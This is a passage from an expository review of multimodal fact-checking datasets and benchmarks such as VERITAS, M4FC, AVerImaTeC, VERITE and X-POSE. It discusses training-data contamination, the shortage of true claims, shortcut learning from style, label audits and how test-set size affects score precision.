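Search helped most models a great deal. With search, Claude Opus 4.6 had an error equivalent to one completely reversed verdict among 22 otherwise perfect ones. Its error on claims with images was lower, at 0.134. Rothermel and colleagues consider 0.1 a reasonable threshold for acceptable fact-checking, and no model's error was that low. They do not appear to have published scores for a later quarter, so the table does not cover models released since.

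Two fact-checking systems built around these models did not improve on them. With Claude Opus 4.6, DEFAME had an error of 0.282 and Loki had an error of 1.638. Loki rated nearly everything misleading and did worse than always answering "unsure".

The best model without search depends on whether models are ranked by error or accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest error but sorted far fewer claims correctly than Gemini 3 Flash, because it gave cautious answers, which add little to the error when they are wrong. Accuracy counts a cautious wrong answer the same as a confident wrong one, so a comparison that reports only one of the two measures can be misleading.

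Gemini 3.1 Pro's 81.1% accuracy is also odd, because it had no search and could not have seen the fact-checks. Part of the explanation is that it tends to label claims misleading. Its error was only 0.049 on misleading claims but 1.210 on acceptable ones. General knowledge could also help, since a model can use it to reject some new claims.

### Whether newer claims are simply harder

The error might instead rise after a cutoff because claims from 2025 are harder than claims from 2021, whatever the model has seen. VERITAS, for example, contains more videos in later years, and videos were the hardest kind of claim for almost every model. Rothermel and colleagues reply that the error also rises for text-only claims. Their chart for this uses the absolute error, which gives large mistakes less weight.

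The reply rules out videos as the main cause, but not a change in topics or in how hard the text claims are. The timing is better evidence of leakage, because the models have different training cutoffs and each got worse on claims from after its own. If the claims had become harder, the models should have got worse at the same time.

Other datasets do not show the same drop. *M4FC* reports results for seven quarters, from early 2023 to the third quarter of 2024, using models whose training data ends in 2023. GPT-4o mini scored between 71 and 79 in every quarter and did slightly better in 2024 than in 2023. The paper concludes that the models gained nothing from leaks in their training data. That seems right for those models, but they were small or older, and a larger model may retain more of its training data.

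In the AVerImaTeC competition, most systems did better on claims from after January 2025, the training cutoff of the winning team's model. That team scored 0.73 on the newer claims and 0.53 on the older ones. Cao and colleagues suggest this is because evidence about recent events is easier to find. But there were only 22 newer claims, so the winner's 0.73 means 16 correct answers.

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, test for contamination without comparing years. They collected 901 English claims from the last quarter of 2025 and asked six models to write a fact-check of each one without searching. If a model's fact-check contained much the same evidence as the real one, they flagged the claim as potentially contaminated for that model. Even among these recent claims, they flagged 17% to 29%, depending on the model.

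Their definition of contamination also covers claims that a model can judge from background knowledge, even if it has never seen the claim or its verdict. One flagged claim was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. A model can reject it by knowing that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30. Calling this contamination is debatable, since human fact-checkers use background knowledge too. Still, such cases make a claim's date a poor guide to whether a system needs to search for evidence.

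He and colleagues then ran the DEFAME system with web search on the flagged and unflagged claims, using six models. All six scored higher on the flagged claims, by as much as 11.3 points of macro F1, though the gap was not statistically significant for GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2. Since both groups come from the same three months, changes over time cannot explain the difference. Flagged claims might still be easier for other reasons, such as more online coverage.

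The ranking of the models also changed, with Gemini 3 Flash first on the claims flagged for it and GPT-5.2 first on unflagged claims. Only 154 of the 901 claims were unflagged for all six models on every measure of similarity, and DeepSeek-V3.2 led on those with 55.9. The method compares only text, so it cannot detect whether a model has already seen the image.

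## The shortage of true claims and how it is filled

Fact-checkers publish enough false verdicts to fill a new batch of test claims every quarter, but they publish very few true ones. When Rothermel and colleagues built VERITAS, only about 0.3% of the ClaimReview entries yielded a claim they could class as acceptable. A dataset for predicting verdicts needs both true and false claims, so most builders take true claims from other sources or write their own. Either method can make the true items look different from the false ones, and a model can learn that difference instead of how to check claims.

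### How few true claims there are

The table covers only claims from fact-check articles. Cao and colleagues report percentages for AVerImaTeC, so the counts for that dataset are those percentages multiplied by the size of each set. They call true claims "supported".

| Data | Claims | True claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fauxtography, Snopes items only | 838 | 197 | 23.5% |
| AVerImaTeC, training set | 793 | 13 | 1.6% |
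| AVerImaTeC, development set | 152 | 4 | 2.6% |
| AVerImaTeC, test set | 352 | 49 | 13.9% |
| M4FC, natural proportions | 4,955 | 292 | 5.9% |

In their 2026 work on posts from X, Papadopoulos and colleagues write that AVerImaTeC has only 17 supported claims. That number matches the training and development sets alone (13 + 4). With the test set, the total is about 66.

The test set also differs from the other two in its share of supported claims, which is about one in seven. Tuning a system on the training set would fit it to a share of one in 60.

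Unlike other publishers, Snopes rates many claims as true. *XFACTA* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2025) collected 600 items that Snopes had rated true between July 2024 and July 2025, about twice as many as M4FC got from 22 organisations over several years. Some of the 600 may not be claims about an image, but they show that dataset builders can find true verdicts if they are willing to rely on one American site.

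### Why fact-checkers write mostly about falsehoods

Rothermel and colleagues attribute the shortage to fact-checkers, who mainly examine misleading claims because those do the most harm. According to *M4FC*, many organisations that publish in languages other than English never write about true claims.

Newsrooms probably apply a second filter. A reporter who finds that a rumour is accurate has less of a story and may not publish one. If so, the archives understate how often the claims that fact-checkers investigate turn out to be true.

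### What a lopsided dataset hides

A program that answers "refuted" every time would be right on 95.3% of AVerImaTeC's training claims and 78.1% of its test claims. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that imbalances like those in AVerImaTeC and M4FC leave too few examples of true claims to train a model effectively.

The shortage of true claims also distorts testing. On the VERITAS claims from early 2026, the fact-checking system Loki, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had an error of 0.080 on misleading claims (0 is perfect and 4 is a complete reversal), while Claude Opus 4.6 with only a search tool had an error of 0.202. Loki would therefore score better on a dataset of misleading claims alone. On acceptable claims, however, Loki's error was 3.195 and Claude's was 0.161, because Loki called almost everything misleading.

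Errors on true claims matter even more in real use, where most posts are presumably accurate. In an invented stream of 1,000 posts, 20 of them misleading, a system that is right 90% of the time on both accurate and misleading posts would catch 18 of the 20. It would also flag 98 accurate posts, so only about one flag in six would be correct. If the system were right 99% of the time on accurate posts, false alarms would fall to about ten, whereas the same improvement on misleading posts would catch only about two more and leave all 98 false alarms.

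### Borrowing true items from the news

The oldest remedy is to take captioned photographs from reputable news outlets and assume that they are true, as Fauxtography, COSMOS and MR2 do. *M4FC* objects that these examples can differ too much from real misinformation in image content, resolution and writing style. An agency photograph is usually sharp, with a caption that gives the place and date in a set form, while a viral post may have a small, compressed picture and an excited sentence. A model can then score well by learning to tell an agency from a Facebook user, without checking whether the claims are true.

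FACTIFY draws on the official Twitter accounts of news organisations. Models reached 99% to 100% accuracy on its refuted claims, which Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute to shortcuts.

#### Matching the news to the falsehoods

For XFacta, Xiao and colleagues still take real posts from news outlets, but they select which ones to keep. They first gathered 1,200 false posts from X, relying on BBC journalists and Community Notes to identify them. They then collected about five times as many real posts from the accounts of CNN, Fox News, *The Guardian* and the BBC, and used two methods to cut these down to 1,200.

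The first was by topic. They sorted all the posts into seven topics, such as politics, science and sports, and kept equal numbers of real and false posts in each. The second was by image. A model called SigLIP turned each picture into a list of numbers describing its content. An algorithm then used optimal transport, a way of measuring how much it would take to turn one collection into another, to select the real posts whose pictures as a group were closest to those in the false posts.

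This removes two easy clues. Without it, a model could learn that pictures of explosions are usually false and pictures of parliament usually true. However, neither step matches the writing style of the real and false posts. All the real posts come from four professional newsrooms and the false ones from other users, so a model trained on XFacta could still learn to recognize the style of a CNN post. Xiao and colleagues describe the dataset as better suited to testing than to training, but because of its size rather than this difference in style.

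A search can reveal the clue again if it finds the story on one of the four outlets' websites, so Xiao and colleagues don't let systems retrieve evidence from the websites used to build the dataset.

They also ran GPT-4o on XFacta and on samples of three older datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy without evidence | Accuracy with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fauxtography | 91.9% | 96.7% |
| NewsCLIPpings | 80.7% | 89.5% |
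| VERITE | 80.1% | 91.9% |
| XFacta | 70.5% | 89.5% |

Xiao and colleagues attribute the high scores on the older datasets to memorisation, since those events could have been in GPT-4o's training data. That is likely part of the reason, but Fauxtography also has the most recognisable true items, two thirds of them Reuters photographs. XFacta is both newer and better matched, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. GPT-4o does not seem to have recognised the newsrooms' style in XFacta, since without evidence it judged only 51% of the real posts correctly, against 90% of the false ones.

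Another weakness of borrowed items is that no fact-checker has examined them. Xiao and colleagues found that some real posts from reputable outlets used pictures of unrelated events. They kept the label "real" because nobody meant to mislead, but their strictest detector marked such posts as fake, and a fact-checker might well have done the same.

### Showing each image and caption twice

VERITE takes its true captions from the fact-check articles instead. Papadopoulos and colleagues chose its layout in response to their findings on two popular datasets.

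#### The evidence from 2023

They trained a small classifier on features from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a comparable form. One version received only the image, another only the caption, and two received both, combined in different ways. If a dataset tests whether a caption fits an image, the versions that receive both should perform best.

On VMU-Twitter, a collection of tweets from the 2016 MediaEval competition on verifying images, they lost.

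| Input | Accuracy on VMU-Twitter |
|---|---|
| Image only | 83.7% |
| Caption only | 74.7% |
| Both, first design | 80.5% |
| Both, second design | 79.7% |

These figures come from models tuned on the test set, to allow comparison with some earlier researchers who had done the same. With a proper validation set, the image alone still scored higher, at 81.0% compared with about 77% for the image and caption together. When Papadopoulos and colleagues gave the trained model one image with three different captions, it labeled all three pairs "true".

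The caption-only model scored highest on COSMOS, at 72.6%, after training on data in which people had written the false captions. Its lead was smaller when the training data had altered names in the captions. After training on genuine captions attached to the wrong photographs, every version scored close to 50%. The models had apparently learned to recognize the wording of false captions, which raised their scores on COSMOS.

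GPT-4o's scores show that these classifiers are long out of date. But the problem they exposed remains in any dataset where one input predicts the label, because a newer model can learn the same pattern.

#### The design

Papadopoulos and colleagues gave VERITE three kinds of pair.

| Image | Caption | Label | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph from the article | Accurate | True | 338 |
| Photograph from the article | False | Miscaptioned | 338 |
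| Similar photograph of something else | Accurate | Out of context | 324 |

Each photograph from the articles, and nearly every accurate caption, appears once in a true pair and once in a misleading one. The team calls this modality balancing.

The false and accurate captions could still be distinguished by their wording, so the team edited both by hand. They deleted words such as "supposedly" and "allegedly", rephrased each false caption to match the grammar of the accurate one, started both with a phrase such as "An image shows", and ran a spelling and grammar check.

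The balance is imperfect because the 324 similar photographs and the 338 false captions appear only in misleading pairs. A program that recognised all of those photographs and nothing else could reach 66.2% accuracy, and one that recognised all of the false captions could reach 67.6%. The balancing therefore limits a model that uses only one input to about two thirds, compared with 33.8% for always answering "true".

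#### What balancing changed

The small classifiers scored far below the cap. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained them on eight mixtures of data and tested them on VERITE. The image-only version scored between 33.2% and 37.5%, the caption-only version between 33.1% and 43.7%, and the better design with both inputs between 47.7% and 52.1%. Using both inputs raised accuracy by an average of 28% relative to the caption alone and 43% relative to the image alone, where a rise from 40% to 50% would count as 25%.

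Some of this improvement came from leaving out items in which the picture merely illustrates a false statement, and some from editing the captions. To measure what the balancing contributed, Papadopoulos and colleagues split VERITE into two tests. One had only true and out-of-context pairs, which share their captions. On that test, caption-only models scored about 50%, and the best version using both image and caption reached 72.7%.

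The other test had only true and miscaptioned pairs, so each caption appeared just once. The caption-only model was ahead again, scoring 64.8%, compared with 64.5% and 58.4% for models trained on the same data with both image and caption. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the balancing is essential and advise against splitting the dataset.

A caption-only score of 64.8% also suggests that the editing did not remove every difference between true and false captions. Some of the remaining differences may be fair clues, such as the implausibility of a false story. One VERITE caption says that a photograph of rubbish at a music festival was taken after a speech by the climate activist Greta Thunberg, and a reader may doubt that without seeing the picture. An accuracy score does not separate implausibility from habits of phrasing, which are not a fair clue.

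VERITE's method takes a lot of manual work, which limits the dataset's size. The editing also removes the tone of the original posts from the false captions.

### Writing true claims from the established facts

M4FC automated part of this process. GPT-4o first extracted from each fact-check article what the fact-checker had established about the image. For an authentic image with a false caption, it then combined the date, place, people and event into a new caption of at most 30 words. The prompt required only facts, with no adjectives, journalistic style or added information. For the Kabul photograph, such a caption might read "Residents of Tacloban, Philippines, aboard a US military aircraft after Typhoon Haiyan, 2013".

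In the setting it calls balanced, *M4FC* replaces the false caption with the new one in half of the cases where GPT-4o produced a new caption. This raises the share of true claims from 5.9% to 26.0%, which still leaves almost three false claims for each true one.

These proportions suggest that M4FC has 1,998 more claims than its 4,982 articles because it includes GPT-4o's captions, not because it includes second-language versions of the fact-checked claims. Adding half of those 1,998 claims to the 292 original true claims gives 1,291, or 26% of the 4,955 items for predicting verdicts.

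#### Biases in the wording and the language

*M4FC* lists the resulting biases in an appendix. The generated claims average 109 characters, compared with 77 for the real ones. They also contain more names of people, places and events, as expected of captions assembled from those items. A classifier trained on the balanced data could learn to label long claims full of names as true.

Without the generated claims, the multilingual data is biased by language instead. Most of its true claims are in English or Portuguese, and some languages, such as Arabic, have only false ones. A model could correctly label every Arabic claim, 12.4% of the total, just by recognising the script. The generated claims give every language some true items, but they also introduce the differences in style.

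The English setting with natural proportions, the only one that *M4FC* recommends for training, avoids both biases, but it has just the 292 true claims that Papadopoulos and colleagues consider too few to train on.

*M4FC* compares two models on the balanced and natural English settings, with and without web evidence, and concludes from this that the biases do no harm for testing.

| Model | Web evidence | F1, balanced | F1, natural proportions |
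|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 69.1 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes | 72.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 74.9 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 77.8 | 77.6 |

No difference exceeds three points, which is reassuring for models that never trained on M4FC, since they could not have learned from it that a claim's length is related to its truth. It is weaker evidence that the generated claims are as hard as real ones. F1 depends on the proportions of true and false claims, which differ between the two settings, so the scores could be similar even if performance on the true claims differs. Scoring the 292 original true claims and the generated ones separately would show whether they are equally hard.

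### Correcting false claims

VERITAS uses rectified claims, which are true claims made by rewriting false ones to match the fact-check article's findings. M4FC's captions are written from a list of facts about an image. Rectified claims start from the false claim instead, so the method also works for text-only claims, videos and fabricated pictures.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about 32,000 corrections, guided by the paragraph explaining why each original claim had failed. Rothermel and colleagues then filtered the corrections with other models. One check compared the new text with the media. Another removed 7,300 corrections (23.1%) that were not "shareable", meaning relevant, not too specific and worth passing on, like a real post. The four models that score VERITAS claims then scored the corrections in the same way. This step removed another 3,100 because the models' scores disagreed,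 and 178 that still did not count as acceptable.

About 17,000 corrections remained after filtering. Corrections easily become dull or pedantic statements that nobody would post. The shareability check addresses this weakness of the method, but it relies on a language model's prediction of what people would share.

Rothermel and colleagues gave original true claims priority over rectified ones when choosing which claims to release, but they had only 147 original true claims. About 99% of the 12,453 acceptable claims in VERITAS are therefore rectified.

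#### Are rectified claims synthetic?

Rothermel and colleagues argue that rectified claims are not synthetic in the usual sense. Most synthetic datasets contain invented falsehoods, which may be unrealistic and could cause harm if they spread. A rectified claim is accurate, concerns a real image or rumour, and rests on a fact-checker's evidence. The argument is sound for the misleading half, because people made those claims. But the acceptable half consists almost entirely of sentences that nobody published, so a system's score on it may not carry over to true posts by ordinary users.

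Human evaluators flagged only about 5% of claims, but that figure covers the whole audit, so it does not show whether the rectified claims had more problems. The evaluators also judged claims one at a time. A person can confirm that a single claim is clear and does not hint at the verdict, yet miss that true claims are slightly longer on average across thousands of sentences.

#### The check for shortcuts

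To test for such patterns, Rothermel and colleagues compared two models on the 147 original true claims, 300 rectified claims and 300 original misleading claims. If the style of rectified claims made them recognizable, the models should have classified them more accurately than the original true claims.

| Model and measure | Original true | Rectified | Original misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, accuracy | 71.4% | 66.3% | 82.0% |
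| GPT-5.2, error | 0.577 | 0.460 | 0.189 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy | 88.4% | 83.7% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, error | 0.264 | 0.270 | 0.349 |

Both models were about five points less accurate on the rectified claims, whereas a shortcut would have made them more accurate. With only 147 original claims, chance alone could cause a gap of that size. GPT-5.2's error was lower on the rectified claims, so its wrong answers there were less extreme. Rothermel and colleagues see no strong evidence of a systematic shortcut, which is a fair reading for unmodified models.

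The check does not cover a model trained on VERITAS. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had not been trained on its labels, so they had not learned from them to associate certain phrasing with the answer "acceptable". A model trained on thousands of labelled claims can learn even a weak association of this kind. Rothermel and colleagues acknowledge that some rectified claims are wordy or unnatural, and that fine-tuning (further training on a particular dataset) or a prompt written for the purpose might exploit the difference.

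Language models also reworded the misleading claims, so a model could not separate them from the true ones simply by recognising machine-written text. It could still learn to treat the phrase "AI-generated" as a sign that a claim is true, because an accurate claim about a fabricated picture usually has to say that the picture is fabricated, and people who post such pictures to mislead do not say so.

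The COSMOS experiments suggest a way to check this. A researcher with access to VERITAS could train a small classifier on the text of the claims alone and test it on a later quarter. Half the claims are misleading, so accuracy well above 50% would show that the text carries information about the label. Running the same classifier on the 147 original true claims would help show whether it relies on style or plausibility. If it labelled the rectified claims true but not the original ones, it would have learned how the language models write corrections.

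## Dataset size against label quality

Even when a dataset's true and false items are well matched, some of its records will be faulty. The person or language model that reads the fact-check article may copy the verdict incorrectly. The image may be irrelevant to the claim, in which case the record cannot test whether software understands pictures, even if the label is correct for the claim's text. The fact-checker may also have been wrong, and every dataset that uses the article then repeats the mistake.

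Each fault needs a different check. Comparing records with their articles finds copying errors, and looking at the image and the claim together finds irrelevant images. A fact-checker's mistake can be found only by investigating the claim again, ideally without reading the article. Most audits that dataset builders publish look for copying errors, which are the easiest to find.

### From a million posts to a thousand claims

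Fakeddit has 1,063,106 Reddit posts with weak labels, but only about 14% of the 300 that Papadopoulos and colleagues sampled were genuine image-and-text misinformation. The rest included jokes and memes, manipulated images whose captions mattered little (41%), and false statements with a decorative picture (4%).

These groups add up to nearly 100% without any truthful posts, so the sample probably came from the 413,197 illustrated posts that Fakeddit labels misleading. With a sample of 300, the true share could plausibly be from 10% to 18%. Fakeddit would then contain roughly 42,000 to 74,000 genuine examples, at least three times the number of misleading claims in VERITAS, but nobody knows which posts they are.

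Training on the whole mixture did not work well. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained a small classifier on Fakeddit that scored 57.9% on the COSMOS test set when given both image and caption. A second design scored 52.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

They got better results from Fakeddit by pairing its misleading captions, which people had written, with genuine news photographs that fitted the captions. In a sample of 100 of the new pairs, they judged 73% to be image-and-text misinformation. Another 6% were true by accident, such as a photograph of firefighters near a fire with the caption "Firemen battling a blaze". Adding the pairs to the training data raised accuracy on VERITE by 9.2%. Because the pairs are synthetic and never circulated, they can't serve as a realistic test.

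Automated extraction from fact-check articles produces much smaller datasets, from 1,676 images in 5Pils to 25,000 claims in VERITAS. Rothermel and colleagues spent about $16,500 on commercial language models and used about 2,900 GPU hours to build VERITAS. The model fees come to 66 cents per released claim. This figure excludes the researchers' time and the largest expense, the original investigations, which newsrooms had already paid for.

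Hand annotation yields about a thousand claims. Cao and colleagues needed roughly 5,000 separate pieces of work to produce the 1,297 claims in AVerImaTeC. This estimate is based on the number of items that entered each of the three main phases and excludes repeat rounds. Annotators also had to practise on 12 to 14 examples before each phase.

### What the audits found

| Dataset | Who checked | Sample | Result | Fault it can reveal |
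|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | At least two people per claim | 204 claims | 97.5% agreement on three classes | Copying errors |
| M4FC | Two crowd workers per article | Up to 20 articles from each of 22 organisations | 86.2% to 99.3% of labels correct, depending on the field | Copying errors |
| M4FC | The researchers | Whole test set | 0.7% of labels wrong | Copying errors |
| 5Pils | Three students | 50 images | 94% to 100% of answers correct, depending on the question | Copying errors |
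| AVerImaTeC | A new group of annotators | 100 claims | Kappa of 0.742 on verdicts | Verdicts that depend on the annotator |
| RW-Post | Two reviewers per article | 100 articles | 76.4% of post links found | Missing posts, irrelevant images |

#### VERITAS

Rothermel and colleagues recruited 12 unpaid evaluators with at least graduate-level training in computer science, and then 46 crowd workers. To qualify, the crowd workers had to answer all ten questions correctly after a training video, and 24 did. The evaluators were native or highly proficient speakers of each claim's language. They read the fact-check article, then scored the claim on the same scales as the language models. The test therefore measures whether models and people read an article the same way, so a fact-checker's mistake would not affect the result.

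People and models rarely disagreed about the direction of a verdict but often disagreed about how certain it was. Their agreement was 97.5% when scores were sorted into negative, uncertain and positive, but 69.1% when sorted into seven degrees of certainty. The degree of certainty also matters for a dataset that scores systems by squared error, though small differences add little to the error.

Agreement also varied by question. It was 97.8% on whether the statement was true and 91.3% on whether the claim presented its image correctly, but only 72.8% on whether the image was authentic. For anyone using VERITAS to train a detector of fabricated pictures, the last figure is the relevant one, not the headline agreement figure.

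The 97.5% is probably a little too high, because Rothermel and colleagues dropped human scores that differed by more than 1 on the scale from −1 to 1. This removed the claims that people interpreted in conflicting ways. They filtered the models' scores in much the same way.

The audit also tested whether four models label better than one. The average of the four had a squared error of 0.034, against 0.042 to 0.076 for the individual models. But on the seven degrees of certainty, Gemini and Claude each matched the human scores more often on their own (73.4% and 72.5%) than the panel did (69.1%). Squared error gives the most weight to large mistakes, so averaging probably helped by reducing severe errors.

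#### M4FC and 5Pils

M4FC first tried using crowd workers to check its labels, but had to exclude 33 of the 79 participants for failing more than five of the 15 attention checks. A label counted as wrong only if both workers said so. Even under this lenient rule, 13.8% of the claimed dates were marked wrong, while 99.3% of the verdicts were counted as correct. Agreement between the workers, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), ranged from 0.32 to 0.81 depending on the field.

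The researchers then checked and corrected the entire test set themselves and found only 0.7% of the labels wrong or partly wrong. *M4FC* concludes that the crowd workers had overestimated the errors. That is likely, given how many of them failed the attention checks. But the researchers were correcting labels from their own pipeline, and people who start from a proposed answer tend to accept it, so a blind re-annotation might have found somewhat more errors. They corrected only the test set, so the training labels remain as GPT-4o extracted them.

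For 5Pils, Tonglet and colleagues asked three students to read the article and mark each of GPT-4's answers as correct, missing or incorrect. A majority of the students accepted every answer about the image's source and whether it had been used before, and 94% of the answers about the photographer's motivation. When all three had to agree, the figure for motivation fell to 76%. Most of the complaints about motivation were for missing answers, which do less damage than wrong ones.

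No student marked any of the 50 dates incorrect, but a sample of 50 without an error is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%, or about 100 images across the dataset. The review covered only the answers to the five questions, so it would have missed errors elsewhere in a record, such as the invented day and month for the Kabul photograph.

#### AVerImaTeC and the meaning of kappa

Cao and colleagues gave 100 claims to a different group of annotators, who wrote their own questions and answers and reached their own verdicts. This is a stricter test than reviewing finished labels because the second group had not seen the earlier answers.

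They report a kappa of 0.742 on the verdicts, using a version by Randolph that treats the four possible labels as equally likely. Two annotators guessing at random would then agree a quarter of the time, and

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so a kappa of 0.742 corresponds to observed agreement of about 81%. The more traditional Fleiss' kappa estimates chance from how often annotators used each label. Because most claims are "refuted", it puts chance agreement at about 65%, and the same annotations then score only 0.450.

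Both numbers are correct. Randolph's version suits lopsided data better, but 0.742 is not comparable with another dataset's Fleiss' kappa. About one verdict in five changed when other people repeated the labeling. The sample included at least five claims with each label, which overrepresents the rare and difficult labels, so the share that would change across the whole dataset is probably lower.

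The reasoning varied more than the verdicts. The second set of questions and answers covered 74.7% of the first, and the first covered 67.2% of the second. There is often more than one good way to refute a claim, so a system graded against a single set of evidence may be marked down for finding other good evidence.

### Whether the image matters, and whether the fact-checker was right

Xu and colleagues checked image relevance directly in RW-Post. They found that 8% of the images were irrelevant and that some others only supplied context. One of these accompanies the claim that Nancy Pelosi removed an "In God We Trust" sign from the US House chamber, but it shows Pelosi and no sign being removed. A system could judge that claim without looking at the picture.

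AVerImaTeC's annotators dealt with this problem at the start by discarding the 14.7% of illustrated claims whose image had played no part in the fact-check. An image collected with a claim may therefore be irrelevant to checking it.

No audit in the table tests whether the fact-checkers were right. The closest check is AVerImaTeC's blind third annotator, who should notice if the fact-checker's conclusion went beyond the evidence. But somebody who had read the article chose that evidence, mostly from the sources the article linked to, so the annotator would not usually notice if the fact-checker had missed an important source. The evidence can also be weak. Cao and colleagues found eight answers that relied on sites from a list of common sources of misinformation.

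Duplicates, such as the 91 that Cao and colleagues removed, would make it easy to test the fact-checkers. Comparing different organisations' verdicts on the same claim, and reading both articles wherever they differed, would show how often professionals disagree about the same image. Agreement would not prove them right, since they may copy one another, but disagreements would show which labels most need checking again.

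### What a small test set costs

Careful labels are expensive, so the best-checked test sets are small, and small test sets give imprecise scores. For a system with accuracy *p* on *n* claims, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin is widest at 50% accuracy:

| Test set | Claims | Margin at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AVerImaTeC re-annotation sample | 100 | ±9.8 points |
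| AVerImaTeC test set | 352 | ±5.2 points |
| One quarter of VERITAS, or all of VERITE | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| M4FC test set, verdicts | 1,478 | ±2.5 points |

A system with a true accuracy of 50% could score anywhere from 45% to 55% on AVerImaTeC's test set, depending on which claims happened to be included. Halving this margin of error would take four times as many claims.

At 90% accuracy, the margin of error on 1,000 claims is 1.9 percentage points. With search, Gemini 3 Flash scored 90.5% on VERITAS claims from the first quarter of 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.6%. Their ranking could easily reverse on another 1,000 claims.

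Comparing two systems on the same claims is more precise than these margins suggest, because only the claims that one system gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. Suppose there are 60 such claims among the 352 in AVerImaTeC's test set. The margin on the difference is then about 1.96 × √60 / 352, or 4.3 points. If the two systems had been tested on separate sets of 352 claims, it would be around 7 points. In either case, a two-point gain on this test set is weak evidence that a new method is better than an old one. Researchers who report only the two total scores leave out the number of claims on which just one system was right, which is needed for this calculation.

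#### The interval around 97.5%

Audits are small samples too. Rothermel and colleagues' 97.5% is agreement between people and models on 199 of 204 claims. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval that is more reliable than the simple formula this close to 100%, runs from 94.4% to 98.9%.

If the sample is typical of the whole dataset, people who read the fact-check articles would reject the labels of between about 260 and 1,400 of the 25,000 claims in VERITAS. That is a good result for an automated process, but the upper estimate is as large as the whole AVerImaTeC dataset.

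The rate for RW-Post is even less certain. Only some of the 100 articles linked to the post, so the margin of error around 76.4% is at least eight points.

#### Errors that size does not cure

Random variation shrinks as a test set grows, and wrong labels do not go away. Suppose a dataset has two classes and a share *e* of its labels are wrong, independently of what the system finds hard. A system with true accuracy *a* will then have an expected score of

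a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

because it gains a point whenever its own mistake happens to match a wrong label. The following invented cases are for a system that is right 90% of the time.

| Test set | Wrong labels | Expected score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 352 hand-checked claims | None | 90% | ±3.1 points |
| 1,000 automatically labelled claims | 2.5% | 88% | ±2.0 points |
| 25,000 automatically labelled claims | 2.5% | 88% | ±0.4 points |
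| 100,000 weakly labelled posts | 20% | 74% | ±0.3 points |

The weakly labelled set gives the most precise estimate of accuracy, but also the most misleading one. Wrong labels also make systems look more alike. A second system with a true accuracy of 80% would score 68% on the weakly labelled posts, so the ten-point gap between the two systems would shrink to six. On the automatically labelled sets, the gap would be 9.5 points, which is close enough for most purposes. Extraction by language models is therefore a sensible compromise for testing, provided the error rate stays near what the audits found.

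The formula assumes that errors in the labels are unrelated to the system's errors, which may not hold. For example, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick are on the panel that labels VERITAS, and Rothermel and colleagues also tested both models on it. If a model misreads a certain kind of claim in the same way in both roles, the test will count its mistake as correct. The effect is probably small, because the panel has four members and works from the fact-check article. Neither model did especially well on the test.

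### The case for more, and rougher, training data

Papadopoulos and colleagues make the strongest recent argument for size in their 2026 paper on evidence triangulation. They object that fact-checked data has too few true claims to train on, and that fact-checkers' claims are tidy, self-contained sentences, while people on social media write jokes, fragments and complaints that make sense only next to the picture.

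Papadopoulos and colleagues' alternative, X-POSE, is the set of 5,704 posts from X on which they also measured the effect of newer evidence. The posts keep their original wording, and their labels come from Community Notes, with 2,881 truthful and 2,823 misleading. A post counts as misleading if a volunteer marked it in a note as factually wrong or lacking important context, and as truthful if a volunteer marked it as factually correct. In both cases the note had to cite trustworthy sources. They left out manipulated and AI-generated images.

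These labels are rougher than a fact-checker's. Other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful, and the share of "helpful" ratings gives a rough consensus score. In the test set of 557 posts, 195 had a note that scored below 50% or had no ratings. Some of those labels are wrong, though not all, since raters may reject an accurate note because of its wording. One post shows the US president speaking behind rain-streaked bulletproof glass in July 2019 and jokes that "they froze him in an ice cube". It is labelled misinformation, although only 7 of 192 raters found the note helpful. A high score can also be unreliable, since a note with six ratings, all favourable, scores 100%.

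#### The experiment

Papadopoulos and colleagues trained their own small model, TRENT, on 4,588 posts. TRENT compares the text with the evidence, the image with the evidence, and the text with the image. It trains in under a minute on an ordinary graphics card. The researchers then trained it again using only posts whose notes had high consensus, and evaluated both versions on test posts whose notes also had high consensus.

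| Consensus required | Posts left for training | Test posts | F1, trained on those posts | F1, trained on all 4,588 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 1,765 | 200 | 64.9 | 67.4 |
| At least 90% | 1,015 | 120 | 66.4 | 70.8 |

In both comparisons, training on more posts with rougher labels gave better results than training on fewer posts with cleaner labels. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that, for TRENT, scale matters more than consensus in training.

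The result is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The gaps are 2.5 and 4.4 points, while the margins of error on 200 and 120 posts are about 6.5 and 8 points. Testing both versions on the same posts makes the comparison somewhat more reliable than those margins imply, but each score comes from a single run. The experiment also lacks a control trained on 1,765 randomly chosen posts, which would show how much the cleaner labels help at equal size and whether a builder with a fixed budget should pay for more posts or better checks.

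TRENT scored higher on posts with high consensus than on the full test set, where its F1 was 63.1. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute this to cleaner labels, but the posts people agree on may also be easier to classify.

#### What the extra data bought

General-purpose models that had not trained on X-POSE came close to TRENT. Gemini 3 Flash scored 61.3 and Gemma 4, an open model, scored 60.9. With a test set of 557 posts, the margin of error is about four points, so it is uncertain whether training on 4,588 posts gave TRENT an advantage over these models. However, once the evidence is ready, TRENT judges the whole test set in under a second, while Gemini 3 Flash took 56 minutes.

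TRENT scored 60.1 and Gemma 4 scored 58.7 on a harder version of the test, which held back the newest posts and used only evidence from before each post. Noisy test labels, which would lower even a perfect system's score, are probably part of the reason these scores are low.

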